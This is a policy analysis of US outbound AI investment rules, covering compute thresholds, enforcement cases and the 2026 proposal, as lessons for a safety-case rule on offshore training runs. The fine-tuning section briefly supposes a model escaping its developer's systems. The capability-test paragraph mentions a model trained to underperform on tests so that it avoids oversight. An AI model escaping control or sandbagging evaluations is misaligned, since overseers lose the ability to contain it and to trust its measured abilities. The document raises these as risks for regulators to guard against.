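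A training rule could reasonably leave contractors out, as the 2024 rule does with most consulting and procurement contracts, or hold them responsible only for what they actually know. Contractors differ in how much they know about a run. A company that sells a standard dataset to fifty developers doesn't know which of them will use it in a very large run, and it couldn't check their answers if it asked. But a staffing company whose engineers operate the cluster may know the size of the run to within a few percent.

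### One run split across five accounts

Suppose a rule requires a safety case for offshore runs above 10^26 operations and forbids US cloud companies from knowingly hosting a run without one. A Californian developer doesn't have a safety case. It opens five accounts with an American cloud company's data center in Malaysia, each in the name of a different company. Each account rents 24,000 chips for 30 days, which gives it

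24,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 2.6 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

Each account is at a quarter of the threshold, but together they reach about 1.2 × 10^26.

The cloud company's own records would be the best evidence against it. Chips working on one model constantly exchange results, so the company would see heavy traffic all day between five supposedly unrelated customers. It might also see the same engineer logging in to several accounts, or all the bills being paid from one bank account. These records are non-public information (factor 3). The company already has them, so the remaining question is whether it considered them.

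Other factors could strengthen the case. A company registry might show that the five customers share a director (factors 4 and 7). The customers might have asked for neighboring racks with fast connections while describing unrelated businesses, or refused to promise not to pool their capacity (factor 6). If a sales manager suggested splitting the order to avoid the questions large customers get, that would be purposeful avoidance (factor 5). Factors 1 and 2 concern whether the cloud company asked each customer about pooling and sought a written promise.

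The traffic alone should be enough to show reason to know, because it has hardly any innocent explanation. An employee who noticed it would probably meet the "awareness of a high probability" standard.

The developer could make the run harder to spot by using the accounts one after another, saving the parameters at the end of each month and loading them into the next account. Without constant traffic between accounts, the cloud company would have to rely on payments, logins and registry records. If the developer rented from five cloud companies in turn and gave each a plausible false answer, none would have reason to know. The developer would still be breaking the law, but only a regulator with usage reports from all five companies could add up the total.

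### Does "reason to know" scare off lawful business?

The main criticism of the standard is that a cautious company will turn away lawful customers when it can't tell how much checking is enough. For example, a cloud company might refuse a university consortium because its members use separate accounts, since the profit on one contract may look small compared with the penalty for getting it wrong.

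Another problem with a training rule is that foreign developers can choose cloud companies that don't ask about their training runs. Rhodium Group describes a similar worry that the outbound program makes US persons a liability to the companies they work with. If customers leave American data centers abroad for foreign ones, the US government loses one of its ways to reach offshore runs.

The usual reply, which Treasury gives, is that a narrower test rewards people for not asking. This is a strong argument against requiring actual knowledge, but a weaker one against a test that also includes awareness of a high probability. That test would already catch an account manager who guessed the truth and stopped asking. Adding "reason to know" would also cover a company that never suspected anything, perhaps because it kept its sales, billing and network teams from comparing notes. Leaving out such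 companies would be a serious gap in a rule for cloud companies, since splitting a training run to avoid detection works only if nobody puts the records together.

A "reason to know" standard seems right for parents, joint venture partners and large cloud providers, but too broad for most contractors. Cloud providers should also get the safe harbor that Treasury denied investors. Treasury refused because investments vary too much, but very large rentals of computing power are few and similar to one another. A provider could qualify for protection by identifying the customers behind its largest accounts, adding together accounts that share owners or payments or have heavy traffic between them, and obtaining a written statement of each training run's size. The protection would lapse if the provider ignored a warning sign. Some investors asked Treasury for similar protection when they relied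 in good faith on a company's answers and nothing contradicted them.

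## The rule in force since January 2025, and the projects it cannot reach

Investors have had to apply these tests to their own deals since January 2, 2025. When it published its October 2026 proposal, the Treasury Department reported that it had received about 100 notices in roughly 21 months, all concerning chips or AI. The filers included venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks, individual investors and entrepreneurs.

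That is about 57 notices a year. Treasury's 2024 cost estimate assumed 318.

### Why the forecast was so high

The Treasury Department deliberately made a high estimate of how many deals the rule would affect. It searched PitchBook, a commercial database of private investments, and found that 180 American investors had made around 318 investments in Chinese chip, AI and quantum companies over roughly three years, from 2021 to 2023. Because the database probably missed many deals, Treasury tripled the yearly average of 106, forecasting about 318 covered deals a year.

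Treasury also assumed that investors would have to report all 318 deals, although some would be banned and others not covered. It called the result a "theoretical maximum upper bound".

The untripled average is a fairer comparison. At 106 deals a year, 21 months would have brought about 185 deals, and Treasury received a little over half that many notices. This comparison is still rough. The rule covers some loans, joint ventures and new facilities as well as the share purchases that PitchBook counts, but PitchBook's AI category includes companies whose models are too small and harmless for the rule to cover.

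If Treasury's estimates per deal are right, the total paperwork has been light. Treasury estimated 50 hours to prepare and submit a notice, up to 40 for extra research and record-keeping, and 10 to learn the rule. At 100 hours each, 57 notices a year would take 5,700 hours, or about three people working full time. Treasury expected to spend $4 million to $8 million on the computer system that receives the notices.

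### Deterrence, fewer deals or silence

The remaining shortfall has several possible causes, and a count of notices can't separate them.

Some investors may have dropped lawful deals to avoid the trouble. One commenter on the 2024 draft predicted this, and the Treasury Department answered that the effect would be nominal. It reasoned that an investor who gives up a deal over research costs must have an almost equally good alternative, since otherwise the cost would be worth paying. This is convincing for a $30 million purchase but less so for a small one, because a notice costs about $11,000 to $26,000 by Treasury's estimate, whatever the size of the deal. The argument also covers only hours of work, and an investor may worry more about misjudging whether a deal is banned, since even a very small deal can bring a penalty of up to $377,700.

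Investors also had reasons unrelated to the rule to avoid Chinese technology companies, including tariffs and export restrictions on both sides. If American investment had fallen by half even without the rule, 100 notices would be about the number to expect.

The other possibility is that investors made covered deals and didn't report them. The Treasury Department says it has been closely monitoring investments that were "either potentially prohibited or not notified". It has penalized one company but has not said how many such investments it found.

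### The first fine

On October 7, 2026, Treasury announced a $200,000 penalty against Amidi, LLC, the parent of the organization behind the start-up investor Plug and Play Tech Center. According to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026), a Chinese fund that Amidi controlled invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a private Shanghai company that develops AI and robots, on April 19, 2025. Amidi never reported the investment.

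The investor and the company were both Chinese, and the deal was tiny by industry standards. Amidi owed a notice only because a US parent must report the notifiable deals of its controlled foreign entities. If the fund completed the deal on April 19, the notice was due by May 19, 2025. Treasury imposed the fine in July 2026, about 14 months later, according to ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026).

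The fine is more than twice the investment. The fixed maximum of $377,700 applied because it exceeds twice the investment ($184,956), and Treasury imposed a little over half of that maximum. Treasury did not disclose how it set the amount, according to 정 (2026), *美, 중국 AI 기업 투자 미신고 자국 기업에 벌금 20만달러*, a Korean news report. By Treasury's estimates, filing would have cost Amidi 12% to 28% of the sum invested, which may be why small deals are the most likely to go unreported.

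Treasury found the deal through its regular market monitoring. The program relies on investors to classify their own deals, so it is encouraging that the agency noticed a $92,000 purchase by a fund in China. But this is one case, and nobody outside Treasury knows how many similar deals it missed.

Enforcement began within months. Treasury issued its *Outbound Investment Security Program Enforcement Overview and Guidance* (2025) two weeks after the rule took effect. By May 2025, Cooley's *US Outbound Investment Enforcement Is Now Live* (2025) was telling clients that Treasury was pursuing possible violations, and Torres Trade Law had heard multiple reports of Treasury contacting venture capital and private equity firms about particular investments. Such inquiries can change behavior even without a penalty, because a fund that has answered Treasury's questions will probably be more careful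 with its next Chinese deal.

### Manus

The best-known inquiry concerned the company behind Manus, an AI agent. An AI agent is a program that carries out, with little supervision, multi-step tasks such as research or building a website. The company, a Chinese start-up, launched Manus in March 2025. That spring the Californian venture capital firm Benchmark led an investment of about $75 million in the company, which moved its base from China to Singapore.

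The news site Semafor reported in May 2025 that Treasury was examining the investment. Rhodium Group says Treasury struggled to justify its review after the company moved its legal home to Singapore.

The case was hard because moving the headquarters and registration to Singapore removes some, but not all, of the grounds on which the 2024 rule treats a company as Chinese. The company would still count as Chinese under the ownership test if founders with Chinese citizenship kept half the votes, but outsiders can't see the share registers and contracts that would show whether they did.

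The other difficulty was that Manus's product worked by giving instructions to models that other companies had trained, including Anthropic's Claude, and merely using a model doesn't count as developing an AI system. The company had also adapted some of Alibaba's openly available Qwen models, but the 2024 rule covers such work only if the changes are substantial. Benchmark could therefore reasonably have argued that it owed no notice.

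Treasury has not announced any penalty against Benchmark. In October 2026, it described Amidi's fine as the program's first civil penalty, so the Manus inquiry had not produced one in the 17 months after it became public. Treasury generally keeps the information it receives confidential, so it may never explain why.

### The COINS Act

Some members of Congress had wanted to control outbound investment since 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). They succeeded on December 18, 2025, when the COINS Act became law as part of the annual defense bill. The program had depended on a presidential emergency declaration, which a later president could end. It now has its own statute, which expires after seven years unless Congress renews it (Latham & Watkins, *Congress Enacts Changes to Outbound Investment Security Program*, 2025).

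The Act adds Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela "under the Maduro regime" to the list of countries of concern. Latham & Watkins calls this largely symbolic, because American sanctions already block most investment in those countries. But a president can waive sanctions, and the outbound rule would then restrict investments that the sanctions no longer stopped. President Trump waived some sanctions on Russia in October 2026, days before Treasury proposed the new rule, according to ABC News. Venezuela's status is unclear because American forces have captured Nicolás Maduro, and Sidley's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025* (2026) questions whether the phrase "under the Maduro regime" still applies.

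The Act requires a process through which investors can ask confidentially, before investing, whether a deal would be banned. Benchmark could have used such a process. Treasury refused to offer one in 2024, saying that answering questions about individual deals would be a poor use of its staff. Treasury's answers under the Act aren't binding on it. Sidley adds that the Act provides no similar process for asking whether a deal is notifiable, though Treasury may tell an investor that when answering whether the deal is banned.

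Treasury may also publish a list of companies that the rule covers, and a company can petition to be added or removed. The list would be incomplete by design, so investors would still have to investigate companies that aren't on it. Busy investors might wrongly treat absence from the list as clearance.

Congress evidently suspected under-reporting too. It ordered Treasury to set up a formal process for finding unreported deals, and to report to Congress every year on notices, enforcement and the program's overall effect. Seward & Kissel reports that the Act authorizes $150 million a year for the program in fiscal 2026 and 2027, which would be about $2.6 million per notice at the current rate of filing. Congress often authorizes more than it later provides, but it seems to have expected Treasury to spend far more effort looking for unreported deals than reading notices.

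The Act narrows the program in one respect. According to Latham & Watkins, its definition of a covered foreign person replaces the 2024 rule's test of financial dependence with a test of ownership. A Singapore holding company that owns small stakes in several Chinese chip designers, and earns most of its income from them, could therefore fall outside the definition.

The Act gave Treasury 450 days to write new regulations, which is how the deadline falls on March 13, 2027.

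### Wider definitions in the October 2026 proposal

Treasury has now drafted those regulations, and several of the changes would have made the Manus case easier. The proposal bans investment in Chinese developers of any AI system, without the compute thresholds of the 2024 rule. According to Rhodium Group, the proposal's definition of an AI system covers anything that runs on a model, including agent software. Benchmark could no longer defend its investment by arguing that Manus relied on other companies' models.

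The proposal also makes it harder for a company to stop counting as Chinese. It expands "principal place of business" to include the place where a company carries out its main activities, wherever its formal headquarters are. Treasury would probably treat a start-up as Chinese if its registration, bank accounts and chief executive were in Singapore but 200 of its 220 engineers were in Wuhan. Rhodium Group thinks this change is meant to prevent another case like Manus.

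The proposal would also count a company as Chinese if a Chinese person can direct its management "whether through the ownership of voting securities, by contract, or otherwise", which goes further than the 50% tests. Suppose the start-up's founder, a Chinese citizen, moves all 200 engineers to Singapore and sells 70% of the shares to European investors, but keeps a contractual right to appoint the management team. If the founder's share of votes and board power also fell below half, the company might no longer count as Chinese under the 2024 rule, but it would under the proposal because the founder can still direct its management.

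Treasury has a sensible reason for this, since a contract can give as much control as a majority of shares. But the test would also cover founders who have really left China. If a Chinese citizen starts an AI company in Singapore and hires and sells there, American funds might still be unable to invest. Because of the words "or otherwise", it is hard to say what such a founder could change to fall outside the test, short of giving up control of the company or changing citizenship.

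The proposal would also tighten some rules about the target company. It adds the 1260H list, the Pentagon's list of companies it links to China's military, to the blacklists that turn a notifiable deal into a prohibited one. The ban would apply even if only an affiliate or subsidiary of the target is listed. But ABC News reports that the proposal would exempt investments of $50,000 or less, an exemption that would not have covered Amidi's deal.

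The proposal would have banned Amidi's deal, because it defines AI systems to include humanoid and industrial robots. Oddly, a ban could leave US parent companies with a weaker duty. They must report every notifiable deal by a foreign company they control, but need only take all reasonable steps to prevent a prohibited one. If Treasury keeps that distinction, a parent whose overseas fund secretly buys into a Chinese robot maker might have a defense that Amidi did not.

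### American executives at foreign companies

The proposal would also add to the duties of individual Americans. Suppose an American is chief operating officer of a Dutch electronics company that wants to buy 10% of a Chinese maker of less advanced chips. Under the 2024 rule, she can approve the purchase without notifying Treasury, because the deal isn't banned. The proposal would require her to file a notice herself.

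The notice would probably ask for details that belong to her employer and the Chinese company, so she would need her employer's cooperation. Her employer might refuse, or it might ask her to stay out of the decision. Rhodium Group expects the new duty to complicate recusals. If she recuses herself properly, the purchase goes ahead and Treasury receives no notice.

A duty that follows individuals therefore gives foreign companies a reason to keep Americans off their investment committees. Excluding them may not matter much at a large Dutch manufacturer with one American officer. At an Asian venture fund where four of the six partners are American, removing them from every Chinese deal would change how the fund works, and the fund might prefer to stop investing in China. The rule has more influence over foreign companies that depend more on Americans.

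### A project with no Americans in it

All these changes expand either the definition of the Chinese side of a deal or the duties of the American side. To be covered, a deal must still have an American side. The Treasury Department noted in the preamble to the 2024 rule that the rule "places certain obligations solely upon U.S. persons."

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose AI models became famous worldwide in January 2025, is an example of what the rule leaves out. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had earlier co-founded High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses computers to trade shares. High-Flyer set up DeepSeek in 2023, funded the research from its own profits, and was DeepSeek's only known backer when the models became famous.

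DeepSeek meets the definition of a covered foreign person without any difficulty. It is registered and managed in China, and it develops large AI models. Its technical report on its V3 model, which it released in December 2024, says that the model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training took about

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

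That is above the 2024 rule's reporting threshold of 10^23 and below its ban at 10^25. An American fund could therefore have bought a stake in DeepSeek early in 2025 by filing a notice, provided DeepSeek had no military or surveillance purpose and was on no blacklist. The October 2026 proposal would make such a purchase illegal.

But neither version imposes anything on DeepSeek. When High-Flyer pays for a training run, no US person acquires, lends or approves anything, so there is no covered transaction. Neither version would apply if DeepSeek raised billions from Chinese technology companies, state funds or banks, either.

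If High-Flyer had an American director, she would have to stay out of any investment in DeepSeek that the rule would ban for a US person, but the other directors could approve it. An American engineer who joined DeepSeek could accept shares as pay under one of the rule's exceptions. An American company could use DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download, because using a model isn't an investment. Export controls, not the outbound rule, cover the Nvidia chips that DeepSeek used to train V3.

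Money from other countries creates the same gap. The rule would apply to a Gulf sovereign wealth fund buying a tenth of DeepSeek only if the fund had a US parent, an American helped direct the purchase, or Americans had invested in the fund on terms that the rule covers.

### Whether other money has replaced American money

American investors supplied a minority of the money that Chinese AI companies raised between 2015 and 2021. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2023 that American investors had taken part in about 17% of investment deals in these companies, and that those deals accounted for 37% of the money raised. The American share must have been smaller than 37%, because that figure includes what Chinese and other investors put into the same deals.

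Those figures show how much there was to replace, but they don't cover what happened after January 2025. One commenter asked the Treasury Department to study whether investors from other countries would step in. Treasury agreed that they might, including investors from countries that are not American allies, but said the share was too difficult to estimate. Its notices don't show whether other investors stepped in, because they record only deals with an American participant.

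A useful test of the ban would be to look at who bought shares in the next funding rounds of Chinese companies that had American backers before 2025. If Chinese and Gulf investors paid similar prices for similar amounts, the ban cost those companies little. If the rounds got smaller or didn't happen, it cost them more. The test would have to allow for DeepSeek's success, which made investors everywhere more interested in Chinese AI.

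Americans can also invest in Chinese AI companies through the stock market. Two of the leading Chinese model developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The 2024 rule exempts publicly traded shares, so an American can generally buy them without notifying Treasury once trading begins. ABC News reports that the October 2026 proposal also excludes many stock purchases. An American fund that can't buy 5% of a private AI company in Beijing may therefore be able to own some of it after it goes public, and early Chinese backers know they can sell to such buyers later.

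This is less of a contradiction than it looks, because Treasury's main concern was the advice, contacts and prestige that come with an active investor. If Treasury is right, replacing a Californian venture firm with a Shanghai one leaves a company with the same cash but fewer introductions to foreign customers and engineers. Nobody has measured how much those introductions help, and DeepSeek did well without them.

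### What allies have done

In 2024 commenters warned that investors from other countries could replace American money, "backfilling capital", and some named the European Union and South Korea as the first places to seek similar rules. The Treasury Department agreed that the program would work better if allies adopted such rules. As an incentive, it created an exception for certain deals involving countries whose controls it considers adequate. Some commenters objected that companies from such a country would gain an unfair advantage unless its rules were as strict as the American ones.

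Other governments have been slow to adopt similar rules. In January 2025, the European Commission recommended that member states review their companies' outbound investments in chips, AI and quantum technology, going back to 2021. The recommendation is not binding, and it asked governments to collect information, not to block deals. Taiwan has for decades required companies to get approval before investing in mainland China, for its own reasons.

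In October 2026, the United States was still trying to persuade other countries to adopt matching rules. The COINS Act orders Treasury and the Commerce Department to develop a common strategy with allied governments, according to Sidley. Rhodium Group describes a concern in Treasury that large American drug companies would lose access to Chinese research while European competitors kept theirs. Rhodium expects Washington to use the economic security clauses in recent trade agreements to press its trading partners to do so.

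Even if every country except China adopted the American rule, those rules would not cover DeepSeek's early funding. A Dutch version would bind Dutch persons and a Korean version Korean persons, but the money came from High-Flyer, which is Chinese.

### Success or blind spot

A defender of the rule can say that DeepSeek does not expose a gap in it. The rule was meant to stop Americans from helping China develop certain technologies, and no American investor helped DeepSeek. It was not meant to stop Chinese companies from spending Chinese money, just as a ban on selling weapons to a country is not meant to stop that country from making its own. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told ABC News that capital "can accelerate military-relevant capabilities just as surely as technology transfer can". On this view, the rule works if Chinese developers are slower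 than they would be with American backing, and one successful developer doesn't show whether they are.

Critics reply that the rule makes companies harder to monitor. An American investor with a board seat learns how large a company's next model will be and who is buying it, and under the 2024 rule some of that information reaches Treasury. That information is lost when the investor leaves. In the 2024 consultation, several commenters argued that restrictions would let non-US investors take over deals and would push companies away from the United States.

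DeepSeek, which critics often cite, is weak evidence for their case. High-Flyer founded it in 2023, well before the rule took effect, and its founder already had money. The rule did not drive away existing American investors. Manus is a harder case for the critics, because it moved closer to American investors by leaving China. If other founders did the same, the rule would be drawing talent out of China. The October 2026 proposal would weaken that incentive by treating any company directed by a Chinese citizen as Chinese, wherever it moves.

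The critics have a stronger case against the proposal's flat ban on AI investment. Investors file notices only for deals they are allowed to make. The Treasury Department wanted these notices partly to increase the government's "visibility" into American investment in sensitive technology and to guide later policy. Once every investment in a private Chinese AI developer is illegal, apart from those that fit an exception, lawful deals will produce almost no notices about AI. Treasury will have to rely on its own monitoring, on tips and on the people who break the rule. It may well accept this loss, since 100 notices in 21 months, spread across two industries, never gave it much detail.

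For investment, the defender has the better argument. Treasury set out to withhold American help, and it can succeed at that whatever DeepSeek does next. The same defense would not work for a rule about training. Suppose that an American developer and a foreign partner plan a large run together in Malaysia, and US law requires the American to prepare a safety case first. The American withdraws to avoid the work, and the partner carries on alone with its own money. Under an investment rule, the withdrawal would be both compliance and success, since the American help has stopped. Under a safety rule, it would also be compliance, but the model would still exist and nobody would have written the safety case.

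## Compute thresholds from their adoption in 2024 to their proposed removal in 2026

A safety rule for training runs needs a way to pick out the runs that matter, because nobody could write a careful safety case for every model. Treasury faced a similar choice in 2024 when deciding which Chinese AI companies Americans should not fund. It adopted two kinds of test, one based on the number of operations used in training and the other on the model's purpose, but proposed dropping both in October 2026.

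### The triggers in the 2024 rule

| What the Chinese company develops | Consequence for a US investor |
|---|---|
| An AI system trained with more than 10^25 operations | Ban |
| An AI system trained with more than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Ban |
| An AI system designed exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or that the company intends for such use | Ban |
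| An AI system trained with more than 10^23 operations | Notice |
| An AI system designed for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, but not exclusively | Notice |
| An AI system that the company intends for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots | Notice |

Meeting the conditions in any one row is enough, and a ban takes priority over a notice. Penetration testing means attacking a computer system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. The 100,000-chip cluster described earlier would pass 10^23 operations in 42 minutes, 10^24 in seven hours and 10^25 in about three days.

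In the tests for purpose, "designed" and "intended" mean different things. According to the U.S. Treasury, developers design a system for a use if they have that use in mind while building it. A company can intend a use even if its developers built the system for something else. If a company builds image-recognition software for shops and then plans to sell it to a police force for tracking crowds, an American can't invest in the company.

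Commenters objected that investors would struggle to tell a system designed for surveillance from one designed exclusively for it. Treasury kept the distinction and suggested evidence investors could use, including the developer's funding, customers, training data and test results. Investors can avoid some of this work because of the operation counts, since the ban applies to any system trained with more than 10^25 operations, whatever its purpose.

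### How Treasury chose the numbers

The June 2024 draft offered three options for the notice threshold (10^23, 10^24 or 10^25 operations) and three for the general ban (10^24, 10^25 or 10^26), with two more for biological models. No commenter chose among the notice options. Several wanted the ban to start at 10^26, the most lenient option, which matched President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. One pointed out that some widely available commercial models had already taken 10^25 operations to train.

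Treasury chose the lowest option, 10^23, for notices and the middle one, 10^25, for the ban. The EU's AI Act also uses 10^25. Treasury based the notice threshold on how many publicly known Chinese models it would cover. For the ban, it also considered how much computation developers were likely to use in future. It concluded that the thresholds would cover several Chinese models, some of them biological, that were large and capable enough to matter for national security.

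Treasury set its compute thresholds to fit the Chinese models of 2024. It did not measure how many operations make a model dangerous, and one commenter called the relationship between computation and biological risk inconclusive. This was good enough for a rule about which foreign companies Americans may fund. But Treasury chose 10^25 operations to single out certain Chinese companies, which is no reason for a safety rule to require a safety case at the same threshold.

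One commenter made the better argument for counting operations, that it was easier to administer than other tests despite its limitations. A developer can estimate the count before training starts, when there is no model to examine.

### What "develop" means

Section 850.211 defines "develop" as any stage before serial production, from design research to prototype testing. The June 2024 draft also counted any modification of someone else's product. A commenter asked Treasury to exclude companies that adapt outside technology for their own use, and Treasury responded by counting only "substantive" modification. Changing a model to improve its performance or give it a new function qualifies, but routine maintenance doesn't.

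Note 3, which Treasury added to the lists of notifiable and prohibited transactions, makes an exception for companies that adapt an outside model strictly for internal, non-commercial use. The exception covers fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new data. It doesn't apply if the company is working on a military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or on digital forensics, penetration testing or robot control.

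That list of exclusions omits ordinary cybersecurity because commenters had complained that the draft treated defensive tools like offensive ones. If a Shenzhen logistics company fine-tunes a downloaded model to spot intruders on its own network, the exception covers it. The exception doesn't apply if the company fine-tunes the model to attack its own network as a test, even though the purpose is still defensive. The company would also lose the exception if it sold the intruder-spotting tool to other companies.

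A training rule would need some exception for fine-tuning, since thousands of American companies adapt models that others trained. It would be better to base that exception on how much computation the fine-tuning took and whether it removed the original model's safeguards than on whether the model is only for internal use. An internal-use test makes sense for investment, where Treasury worries about what a Chinese company will supply to others. But an AI developer can cause harm with a model it never sells, for example if the model has access to the developer's own systems and escapes from them.

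### Which operations count

The 2024 rule counts the computing power used to train a system, a measure that was clearer when training meant one long run over text from the internet. When a company trains one model to imitate another, a practice called distillation, Treasury counts the training of both. But it is unclear how much imitation is enough for both to count, for example if a company trains mostly on ordinary text and takes only 1% of its data from a stronger model.

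Developers also use synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for use in training. Writing takes about two operations per parameter per token, since the model makes predictions but no corrections. If a model with 200 billion parameters writes 10 trillion tokens, that takes

2 × 2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 4 × 10^24 operations,

or 40 times the notice threshold. Whether this counts depends on whether producing training data is part of training. If the company bought the text from a supplier, it performed none of those operations itself.

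The same problem arises with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10^24 operations to train a 100-billion-parameter model on text. The model then writes 4 trillion tokens of attempts at mathematics and programming problems, and the company trains it on all of them.

- Writing the attempts takes 2 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 operations.
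- Training on them takes 6 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^12 = 2.4 × 10^24 operations.

Counting the writing raises the total from 9.4 × 10^24 to 1.02 × 10^25 operations. An American can invest at the lower total after filing a notice, but investing at the higher total is illegal.

If updates count toward a model's total training compute, repeated fine-tuning can eventually push the model over the threshold. A model that starts at 6 × 10^24 operations and gains 5 × 10^23 each month would pass 10^25 with the ninth update. Treasury's practice of adding together the parts of a combined system suggests that updates do count. It would be strange if a company could avoid the ban by renaming the model each month, but at some point a much-revised model does become a different one.

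These ambiguities matter only for companies near a threshold, and most are not. Checking the total is a larger problem, because only the developer has complete records and outsiders can work out little more than an upper limit from the chips. For example, if a developer is billed for 20 million chip-hours and each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the total is at most about 2.9 × 10^25 operations. If the developer reports 9 × 10^24, it may have used the rest on failed runs and small experiments, which probably don't count, or it may be understating the total.

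A US regulator could check how much compute an American developer used much more easily than an investor can check a company in Hangzhou. It could require the developer to keep training logs and compare them with the cloud company's bills, even for an offshore run. It could also specify in advance which operations count toward the threshold. The list should include distillation, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, because a developer near the threshold could otherwise shift work into whichever method the rule leaves out.

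### How a fixed threshold erodes

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations, through better data, better model designs and better training methods. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If so, the number of operations needed to match a model that took 10^25 in late 2024 is, after *t* years,

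10^25 / 6^*t*.

After two years, in late 2026, training an equally capable model would take 10^25 / 36 operations, or about 2.8 × 10^23. The 100,000-chip cluster that needed three days to train the original would need about two hours to train this one.

The 2024 rule took effect in January 2025 and barred Americans from investing in Chinese developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. In late 2026, the same rule would let an American invest in a Chinese company that had just matched such a model using about 2.8 × 10^23 operations, provided that the investor filed a notice and the company had no military or surveillance purpose. By the middle of 2027, about 2.6 years after the rule took effect, matching the model would take fewer than 10^23 operations, and the investor would not need to file a notice.

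The conclusion would hold even if efficiency improved only threefold a year. The number after two years would then be 1.1 × 10^24, still far below the threshold for a ban. The calculation assumes that a Chinese company can use the latest methods, which is more likely when developers publish them than when they keep them secret. The threshold may therefore erode more slowly for companies behind the frontier.

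The same erosion affects higher thresholds. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training computation had typically been too high. A law that required safety cases only above 10^26 would therefore have missed most of Anthropic's models that year, unless it counted operations more broadly than Anthropic did. Outsiders relying on the public estimates would have expected it to cover more of them.

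Computation still matters, and Kaplan himself called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Operation counts can rank two models fairly well if both were trained in the same month with similar methods. They are much less useful for comparing a model from 2024 with one from 2026, a comparison that a fixed threshold requires.

### The proposed ban on every "super intelligence system"

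The October 2026 proposal would remove the compute thresholds and ban US persons from investing in a covered foreign person that develops any "super intelligence system", or SI system. "Superintelligence" is President Trump's favored term for AI, according to the Associated Press, so the ban is not limited to systems that outperform humans. The definition covers agent software, robots, self-driving vehicles and drones, according to Rhodium Group. The ban would apply even if the company receiving the investment developed only a small recipe-recommendation model.

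Rhodium Group says Treasury dropped the old tests because AI is advancing too fast for a single benchmark to separate advanced models from the rest. The erosion calculation supports this. But Treasury could have lowered the number or revised it every year for the same reason, and it proposed a total ban instead. Treasury is still taking comments on the proposal and could still restore some form of threshold.

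A flat ban helps both investors and Treasury. Investors no longer need to ask how many operations it took to train a model, whether reinforcement learning counts, or what the developers intended. They do lose deals with companies that pose no threat, but the loss is limited because investors reported only about 100 deals in 21 months under the 2024 rule, and American funds can invest in similar companies at home.

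### Why a safety rule can't copy it

A duty on every AI developer would cost far more than one limited by a compute threshold. Without a threshold, a person-based rule would apply to an American doctoral student in Zurich who trains a small model to recognize bird calls, because she is a US citizen. It would also apply to the Canadian test site of an American tractor maker whose machines steer with a camera and a model. A safety case for either system would not be useful, because neither has the kind of ability that a safety case is meant to examine.

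If 10,000 American developers each spent 1,000 hours on a safety case, the total would be 10 million hours, the work of about 5,000 people for a year. Treasury estimates that investors spend about 5,700 hours a year on notices under the 2024 rule. Government reviewers would also have to pick out the handful that mattered from thousands of safety cases.

A safety rule needs a trigger, even an imperfect one, because a duty imposed by mistake could stop a small developer from working at all. A ban on funding rivals can be broad because an investor who is wrongly barred loses one deal among many. A safety rule without a trigger could work if its duty were very small, such as entering a model's name in a register, but registration would not make anyone examine whether the model was safe.

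### Other triggers

LawAI, a legal research institute, said in comments on a draft report by a California working group on frontier AI that a threshold should be clear, measurable, verifiable and related to the risk. On those grounds it preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to tests based on the developer, though only "at present". Anthropic's figures have since weakened the case that compute is related to the risk.

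Revenue is the easiest test to verify, because companies already keep audited accounts, and some state laws use it alongside a threshold of 10^26 operations. It also keeps students and small start-ups out of a rule. However, a developer can train a powerful model before it earns any revenue from products. High-Flyer, a hedge fund, paid for DeepSeek's early research from its trading profits, so a test of DeepSeek's own sales would have been almost useless to a regulator. A rule would have to count the revenue of the whole corporate group; otherwise a developer could put each offshore training run in a new subsidiary with no sales.

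Research spending is a better measure than the cost of the final training run because it also includes the experiments behind a model. DeepSeek's report on V3 put the cost of renting chips for the final run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. A threshold on the cost of one run would miss most of what such a developer spends. A threshold on a year's research spending would also be harder to avoid by splitting a run or shifting work into synthetic data.

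A spending threshold is weak because spending is hard to compare across companies. Companies that buy chips spread the cost over several years, companies that rent them don't, and a conglomerate's research budget may include drugs or phones. Tax records would not solve this problem for offshore runs, because the main federal research credit excludes research done outside the United States. Spending also identifies the developer, not the training run. A company over the limit might train hundreds of small models a year, and the rule would still need a way to tell which ones require a safety case.

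Capability tests measure the risk most directly. The duty would apply if tests showed that a model could, for example, break into a well-defended network or help someone make a pathogen. But a model must exist before anyone can test it, and a safety case is meant to be finished before training starts. A regulator could test the developer's previous model, or saved versions of the new one partway through training. Either would give a late or approximate answer, and a developer could avoid the duty by training a model to do badly on the tests. In 2024 the U.S. Treasury said it would watch for better benchmarks to use in future updates, but in 2026 it proposed using no benchmarks.

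One commenter on the 2024 draft suggested a hardware trigger, under which the ban would cover companies with computing clusters above a certain theoretical capacity and connections between machines faster than 100 gigabits per second. Treasury replied that it needed more time to avoid harming clusters with ordinary commercial uses. An advantage for offshore training runs is that the company that owns the data center knows its capacity and can report it before training starts. But a hardware trigger would also cover many clusters that never train a large model, so it would work better as a reason to ask questions than to demand a safety case.

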